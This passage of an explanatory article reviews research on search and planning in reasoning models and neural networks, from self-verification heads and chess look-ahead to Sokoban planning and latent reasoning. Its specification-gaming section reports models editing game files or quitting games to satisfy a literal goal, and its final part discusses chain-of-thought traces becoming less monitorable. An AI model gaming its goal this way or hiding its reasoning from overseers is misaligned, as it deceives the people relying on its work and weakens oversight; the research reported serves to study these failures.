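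Wentworth calls such a process retargetable, because giving it a new goal is enough to redirect it. A program that can plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which may be a sub-goal of the longer trip. He expects trained networks to learn general search partly because, he argues, training favours compact solutions, and one procedure that handles many goals and sub-goals takes up less of a network than a separate procedure for each.

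*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the optimizing.

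They also show why behaviour during training can't reveal which objective a system has learned. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze with a blue door and some other red object. Similarly, a model trained only on make-24 might have learned to reach 24 or to reach the number in the prompt, and only a new target would show which.

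A model that follows the prompt fits this definition awkwardly, because the prompt contains only part of the objective. "Make 24" gives the target number, but the model must have learned the requirements to use all four numbers and end with a single result. To count as an optimizer, it would have to combine the written and learned parts into one objective and use that objective to choose among candidates.

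Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that advanced models will work like this. He considers retargetable search a very specific hypothesis about intelligence, supported only by weak arguments. In a discussion with Wentworth, he also argued that search is less computationally efficient than heuristics, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of its ability comes from generating good plans to compare.

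Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 possible lines solves a puzzle. A model that tries ten lines at random will succeed about 1% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs about a 21% chance on each try, so its proposals have to be roughly 200 times as likely to work as random ones. If training has tuned those proposals to a target of 24, changing the target to 36 will leave the model with ten attempts suited to 24, and it may fail even if it correctly rejects them all.

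Wentworth replied that useful heuristics depend mostly on the environment, not on the goal. Straight-line distance can guide a search between any two points in a maze, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. Someone with little free time should first look for a gap in the calendar, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. Shah accepted that a network could contain a general search procedure and use it on sub-problems, but he expected most systems to be tuned closely to their training domains, with search playing a smaller part. They therefore disagree partly about how large a part search plays, and retargeting experiments could help settle this by measuring how quickly performance falls as goals become less familiar.

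### A goal the model has to infer

Xiang and colleagues also treat the prompt as only part of the goal. In their account, the reward r(S, q) is a fixed function of the question q and the solution S, but the model isn't given this function in advance. It has to infer from the question and its training which solutions would be accepted.

A model can be unsure which answer satisfies a rule, or unsure of the rule itself. In make-24, it knows the rule and can check any complete solution with a little arithmetic, but it doesn't know which of the 3,888 lines will pass. If the prompt is "write a convincing proof", the model may also be unsure of the rule, because the prompt doesn't specify who has to be convinced or how much detail that person needs. More searching can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but won't necessarily reduce the second, so a model could search very well for a proof that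 meets the wrong standard.

Training for reasoning has concentrated on exact goals because programs can check them. Xiang and colleagues gathered about 1.48 million mathematics problems and kept about 734,000 for reinforcement learning. They removed requests for proofs and multi-part questions because these are hard to grade, and multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because a model could guess the answers. A model trained on the rest would get a lot of practice at reaching a definite answer but very little at judging whether an argument is convincing.

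For problems without a checkable answer, they suggested another reward. The model would write some reasoning Z, and the reward would depend on how likely the model then considered a known solution S:

reward = log p(S | Z, q)

This removes the need for a verifier at that stage, but it also changes the goal from convincing a reader to making one existing proof easier to predict. Reasoning that leads to a different valid proof could therefore receive very little reward.

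Xiang and colleagues also proposed letting the prompt set part of the reward. Instructions such as "Work as quickly as possible" and "Take as much time as needed" would each have their own discount factor γ, and a correct answer after n tokens would be worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.9999, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens but only 0.37 after 10,000. A model trained this way might learn to weigh accuracy against length as the prompt requires, or it might learn just one fast habit and one slow one. Testing it on an unfamiliar instruction that calls for a speed in between would help distinguish the two.

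### Where the model checks its answers

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for a goal test inside a network. They used the R1-Zero method to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown. The trained model wrote its attempts in a rigid format and gave a verdict on each. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried these combinations in order:

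| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 (a mistake, the correct result is 6) | Not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | Not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | Not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | Not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | Works |

The verdicts depend on the target, but the order of the attempts doesn't appear to. The model keeps the numbers in the same order and changes the operations. If the target had been 46, the same list would have reached it on the second attempt. So on small puzzles, a model could pass a retargeting test by generating attempts in a fixed way and checking each one against the goal in the prompt. This would be a real but crude search, and it would fail on problems with too many possibilities to list.

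To find out how the model judged its results, Lee and colleagues studied its attention heads, the parts of a network that let it draw on particular earlier tokens. When the model had just produced a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. The researchers switched off these heads in 300 cases where the model had found and recognised a solution. In nearly every case, the model no longer accepted the solution and kept trying others. Switching off only three of the heads had almost the same effect.

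This is good causal evidence that the model compares its results with the prompt. The comparison could be very simple, though, because these heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. The model may only need to detect that the "28" it has just calculated also appears in the prompt. That method can't be used to judge whether a proof is convincing. Lee and colleagues say that many tasks probably require checks based on general knowledge instead, and that they haven't identified the whole mechanism even for Countdown. Their main experiments also only disabled the check. Redirecting it to another number would have tested retargeting more directly.

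The result was less clear in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Lee and colleagues had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads to get a similar effect. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct answer at first and then corrected itself. Its checking is evidently more robust, perhaps because it has several ways to check. Before any reinforcement learning, the original Qwen model also relied on heads that attend to the target. Reinforcement learning therefore probably strengthened a check that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

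In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general signal of correctness. They divided traces from six reasoning models into passages that each contained a possible answer, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each passage to predict whether the answer was right. They measured how often a probe scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, which would happen half the time by chance. On problems like those used to train the probes, the rate was mostly above 70%, and above 90% for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems.

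The signal carried over better to some subjects than to others. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored 80% on harder competition problems but 56% on logic questions. A probe trained on those logic questions scored 67%. If the model had a single internal signal for "this meets the goal", we would expect the probes to transfer better, although a probe can also fail to transfer because it has learned something specific to its training data.

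Even an accurate probe might be detecting confidence rather than a comparison with the stated goal. To distinguish them, one could keep a trace that ends in 36 and change only the question before it. A signal that depends on the goal should be strong after "make 36" and weak after "make 24", while confidence in the arithmetic should stay about the same.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the model often didn't act on the signal. When they stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe was at least 90% confident in an answer, it used 19% fewer tokens and was just as accurate. Lowering the threshold to 85% saved 24% of the tokens and reduced accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. An ordinary search program stops when a state passes the goal test. The model seems to have had much of the information needed for such a test, but when it stopped also depended on something else.

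### Questions that have no answer

If the prompt is the goal, a question that can't be answered should leave a search with nothing to find. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li et al., 2025) tested this with several kinds of defective mathematics question. Some asked for the value of a formula without defining its variables. Others combined a story about cookies with a question about pencils, or left out a number that the solution needed. The table shows results for grade-school problems with a missing number. To count in the last column, a response had to identify the flaw and either decline to answer or ask for more information.

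| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, missing number | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first two are ordinary models, and their answers were about the same length whether or not the number was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when it was missing. Most of them declined less often than the ordinary models, but o1 declined more often, so training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it decline less.

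The extra length is compatible with search. A program that looks for a way to make 24 when no solution exists has to check every possibility before it stops. But the program would then report failure, whereas R1 usually gave an answer that the question didn't support. It did so even though 95.5% of its traces included doubt about whether the question was solvable, on average by about the second step. After that, R1 kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant.

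Xiang and colleagues' account of reward suggests an explanation. DeepSeek rewarded mathematical answers only if they matched a known answer, so R1 would have had little reason to learn that "this can't be answered" was acceptable. Because nearly all its training questions had answers, guessing the missing number could be a sensible way for R1 to get a reward. On this reading, R1 is still pursuing a goal, but training shaped that goal more than the words of the prompt did.

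A model can also learn this behaviour from few examples. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 50 of R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. Its answers to grade-school problems then became longer, especially when a number was missing, and it less often declined to answer. So few examples probably taught it to keep writing when the answer was unclear, rather than a new way of working out what a question requires.

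### Winning by changing the game

A model can also take the stated goal more literally than its author intended, which is called specification gaming. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models told to win at chess sometimes altered the record of the game instead of winning by legal moves. This is hard to explain as a habit of playing chess, since ordinary games contain no such move. It suggests that the models considered other actions because those actions would also produce a win.

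*Winning at All Cost* (2025) examines how this behaviour depends on the prompt. The experiment gave models a small game and editable files containing the game's current state, its program and the opponent's code. The table shows what o1 did under six prompts, using the study's labels.

| Prompt | Legitimate moves | File edits | Left the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| norm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
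| evil | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| hard | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| creative | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| no_lose | 42% | 3% | 55% |

The last row looks most like retargeting. A player can avoid losing by leaving the game, but has to stay to win. o1 left more than half the time under this prompt and never under the others. We would expect this if o1 were searching over consequences, although the prompt may also have made leaving seem more acceptable.

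The "creative" prompt is harder to interpret. If winning was still the goal, something other than a new goal caused the large increase in file edits. The prompt may have widened the range of actions that o1 considered, changed its estimate of what the user would accept, or triggered a habit of looking for tricks. Overall, o3-mini edited files in 37.1% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%. The figure for o1 is the average of its rates on the six prompts, so the overall figures depend heavily on which prompts the experimenters chose.

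*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same general problem in models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, and models exploited loopholes more often at higher reasoning effort. We would expect both results if more reasoning meant a wider search for ways to satisfy the literal goal. But the paper explicitly leaves open how much of the behaviour comes from loopholes that earned rewards during training and how much from a general style of reasoning. The companies don't release their training environments, so outside researchers can't easily find out.

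### Goals or habits?

The two accounts overlap. A habit of comparing every result with a number in the prompt is already a simple search for a stated goal. Wentworth acknowledges that even people, his main example of general search, act on stored solutions most of the time. The important question is how far a goal can differ from those in training before the model stops following it.

The evidence suggests that the prompt plays a real role when the goal is exact and of a familiar kind. The Countdown networks adapted to new targets, and Lee and colleagues showed that at least one of them used the target to judge its results. Habit is a more plausible explanation when the question is defective or the standard of success is vague, because the model then has to fill in the goal from its training. R1's answers to impossible questions are the best example.

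None of these studies changed only a problem's goal and then recorded which branches a general reasoning model kept. *Winning at All Cost* varied the prompt but counted the models' actions, not the alternatives they rejected. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, the most recent, compared models, levels of effort and safeguards.

An experiment could keep the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 but ask for a prime number between 50 and 60. This would keep the arithmetic of make-24 but change the kind of goal. One solution is 4 × 9 + 10 + 13 = 59. A model that searches for the stated goal should check whether its results are prime and stop at 59. A model that relies on habits from make-24 might start with 10 − 4 again and treat 36 + 10 + 13 as far too large.

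## Is there search inside the network that the trace does not show?

A trace can contain a search that has little effect on the answer, as the experiments with deleted branches suggested for four-in-a-row. It can also omit a latent search, which runs only in the network's activations, so the model may have searched even if its trace fails the test of form. To find out, researchers have to read and alter the activations.

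### What fits between two tokens

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and applies them in order, once per token. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it but not its own. If each step of a calculation takes one layer, a network with 15 layers can do at most 15 steps that depend on each other before it produces a token.

Working in parallel can stretch this limit. Suppose the network has to follow a chain of eight arrows. The first layer can join neighbouring arrows into links of two, the second can join those into links of four, and the third can join those into one link of eight. Ten layers could in principle cover 1,024 arrows. But a depth-first search can't easily use this shortcut, because it tries the next branch only after the current one fails. A latent search is therefore more likely to follow many branches at once for a few steps.

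Searching more broadly also requires more circuitry. The network uses each layer's weights only once per token, so evaluating ten candidates while producing a single token would take ten copies of the evaluation circuit. Spreading the candidates over several tokens avoids this, since the same weights process every token.

Writing tokens lifts the limit on depth, because each new token enters at the bottom layer and the calculation can run through all the layers again. With 15 layers and 1,000 tokens, up to 15,000 steps can follow one another. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, while the activations behind it can consist of thousands of numbers. Attention also gives later tokens access to earlier activations, but each layer receives only what lower layers produced, so this passes on information without adding depth. A long search in which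 each step depends on the last therefore has to pass through the written tokens, even if a reader wouldn't recognise it there.

### Looking ahead in chess

The best-known evidence of latent look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. This makes it easier to interpret, because information about a move tends to be stored in the tokens for the squares involved.

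They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. They then looked at the third move of the best line, the player's next move after the opponent replies. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of first move should depend on information about the third.

Their main method was activation patching. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the log odds of the right first move fell. Patching the square where the third move would land, in one of the later layers, lowered them by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential of the other squares averaged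 only 0.55, excluding the landing square of the first move and the altered square itself.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. They set the single number that controls this link to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, and the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

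As with Othello-GPT, the interventions are stronger evidence than the probe. But the puzzles were a small and unusually tactical sample, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle. They say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Leela evidently processes both lines, and what happens later in each affects the choice between them. The comparison could be very simple, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so lowering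 one move's score raises the probability of the others. Still, a basic search also gives each line a score and favours the higher one.

Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh. But the effects varied a lot with the pattern of squares in the puzzle, and some attention heads mattered mainly in positions that led to checkmate. This looks more like a collection of specialised circuits than one general procedure. A minimax search also depends on the opponent's best reply. Probes could partly predict the opponent's moves, but those moves had no significant direct effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

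These findings affect how to interpret a well-known result from 2024. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to play chess by imitating Stockfish's evaluations. Without a search program, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Ruoss and colleagues removed only the external search, so the network could still have learned to look ahead in its layers. The result therefore doesn't show that grandmaster-level chess is possible without search. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela in both design and strength, so it may well look ahead. Playing strength alone can't show whether it does, because a very good policy and a shallow latent search could choose the same moves.

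### When the output overrides the look-ahead

Latent look-ahead may fail to determine the answer, just as a written search can. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They call these "forgotten puzzles", and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

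Since Leela has 15 layers, some intermediate layers would produce the right move by chance. To check whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns. The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still predict that move with up to 79% accuracy. Leela also has a second output that estimates who will win. When they gave the network the positions after each move, this output rated the right move higher than Leela's choice in 97% of cases.

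The right moves were usually aggressive, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but Leela mostly played quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe moves because these are usually best in ordinary games. When they altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Part of the effect must therefore come from making Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles, rather than from releasing a solution it had already found. The result is still a warning that finding a search circuit in a language model isn't enough to predict what the model will do.

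### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The most complete account of search inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A small recurrent network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), learned the game by reinforcement learning. It runs its three layers three times before each action, which allows nine steps in sequence, and it keeps its activations from one action to the next. The DRC can therefore continue a calculation over many actions without writing anything.

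Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the network formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

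Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from a search, which must compare several plans. They found strong evidence of a plan. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to make the probe predict another direction, the box went that way 49% of the time. In 82.5% of trials, the edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. But they found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search.

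They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo. Its plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times, so the circling seems to give it time to compute. The moves alone show a pause, but not the routes the network was evaluating.

A year later, several of the same researchers found much of the missing mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular groups of activations, which they call path channels. A high value on a square in the "right" channel means that a box there will go right. They worked out how the network builds a route from its weights:

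1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each route by a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Where a route meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where two routes for one box compete, the directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

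To test the last step, they built a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but when they cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. They also erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 points.

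This network has nearly all the parts of a search. It generates alternatives, predicts where each push leads, abandons routes that fail and chooses among the rest. It also takes its goal from the board, since the backward routes start at the targets. Evaluation is the weakest part. Each extra step reduces the agent's reward, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first, apparently not because it compares predicted scores.

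So training can produce latent search even when nobody has built a search procedure or a world model into the network. It's less clear that a language model would learn the same thing, because the DRC plays only one game, its activations form a grid that matches the board, and, being recurrent, it doesn't have a transformer's limit on serial steps.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In language models, the clearest evidence of planning involves rhymes. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into the activations for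 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

The interventions show that the future word shapes the line before the model writes it, but not how the model picks the word. The model could have searched, by predicting whether "rabbit" or "habit" would make a better line. It could also have recalled both as rhymes for "grab it" and used whichever association was stronger, which would not be search. It would be much stronger evidence of search if an experiment made one rhyme lead to a bad sentence and found that the model dropped it for that reason.

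Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Reading a future word from the activations is not enough. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output far in advance, but the model isn't planning.

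Five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were given sentences to continue, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the activations that represented the future noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed made it more likely. The effect on "a" was close to zero, probably because "a" is the default and needs no planning.

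A related test shows that a model can work out a later word without planning for it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is", because one dog remains. Some of the smaller models could find the answer but still wrote "are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time on 985 rhyming couplets and often identified a rhyme in advance. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, even these models rarely built the line around it. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning, mainly in rhyming, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Both studies require words in the middle of the line to help reach the rhyme, but they may differ in how they measure that help. A rhyme can make some earlier words slightly more likely without organising the whole line.

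*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a stricter test to locate the plan. While the model writes, it replaces the activations at one position with those from a run aimed at a different rhyme. The position counts as a causally active planning site only if the output moves substantially towards the new rhyme. A position where a probe merely predicts the rhyme unusually well counts as "planning-compatible".

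These studies suggest that language models can represent a target and work towards it without stating it in their output, and that larger models do this better. But planning a word or a line ahead is much simpler than searching for a proof. None of the studies shows a language model following several lines of reasoning in its activations and rejecting the worse ones, as the Sokoban network does with routes.

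### Reasoning without words

Developers could also design a model to reason in its activations. In 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, only the chosen token enters the bottom layer at the next step. Coconut skips the token and feeds the final activations back in as the next input. Each "continuous thought" gives the network another pass through its layers, as a written token would, without compressing the result into the 17 bits of a token.

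The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model, on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, a few at a time. The resulting model, Coconut, correctly answered 97.0% of the questions in ProsQA, a set of artificial logic questions that require finding a path through a graph, compared with 77.5% for written chain of thought. They interpreted this as a sign that a continuous thought can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

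The paper's control experiments weaken that explanation. A model trained in the same gradual way but without continuous thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, so most of the gain there seems to come from the training schedule. On grade-school mathematics, however, removing the continuous thoughts cut accuracy from 34.1% to 21.6%, though written chain of thought scored higher than both, at 42.9%.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why continuous thoughts could help. Suppose arrows lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. A written search has to follow B or C first. In their construction, each point has its own vector, and a continuous thought is a scaled sum of the vectors of every point reached so far:

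```
start            A
first thought    A + B + C
second thought   A + B + C + D + E
```

The network does a breadth-first search. At each step, attention finds the arrows that leave any point in the sum and adds the points they lead to. To decide which of two goals is reachable, the network checks which one's vector is in the final sum. Zhu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough, with as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its points. When a network with a fixed number of layers reasons in writing, the best known guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

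The construction shows that one vector can hold several branches of a search, but it includes every reachable point in the sum, promising or not. Keeping every point works for graphs small enough to give each point a clearly separate vector. In mathematics, the network would still need value estimates to select which branches to keep.

If developers adopted this kind of reasoning, a trace would leave out the part of the search that happens between words. Ordinary reasoning traces may already be getting harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable, so a reader can learn less from it about how the model reaches an answer. Astra's narrow written trees are therefore weaker evidence that it considers few alternatives. The loss of monitorability isn't evidence of latent search, because a trace can also become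 less informative by getting terser or using words in unusual ways. If Astra is an ordinary transformer, a long serial search would still have to pass through its tokens, but the branches might no longer be recognisable in the text.
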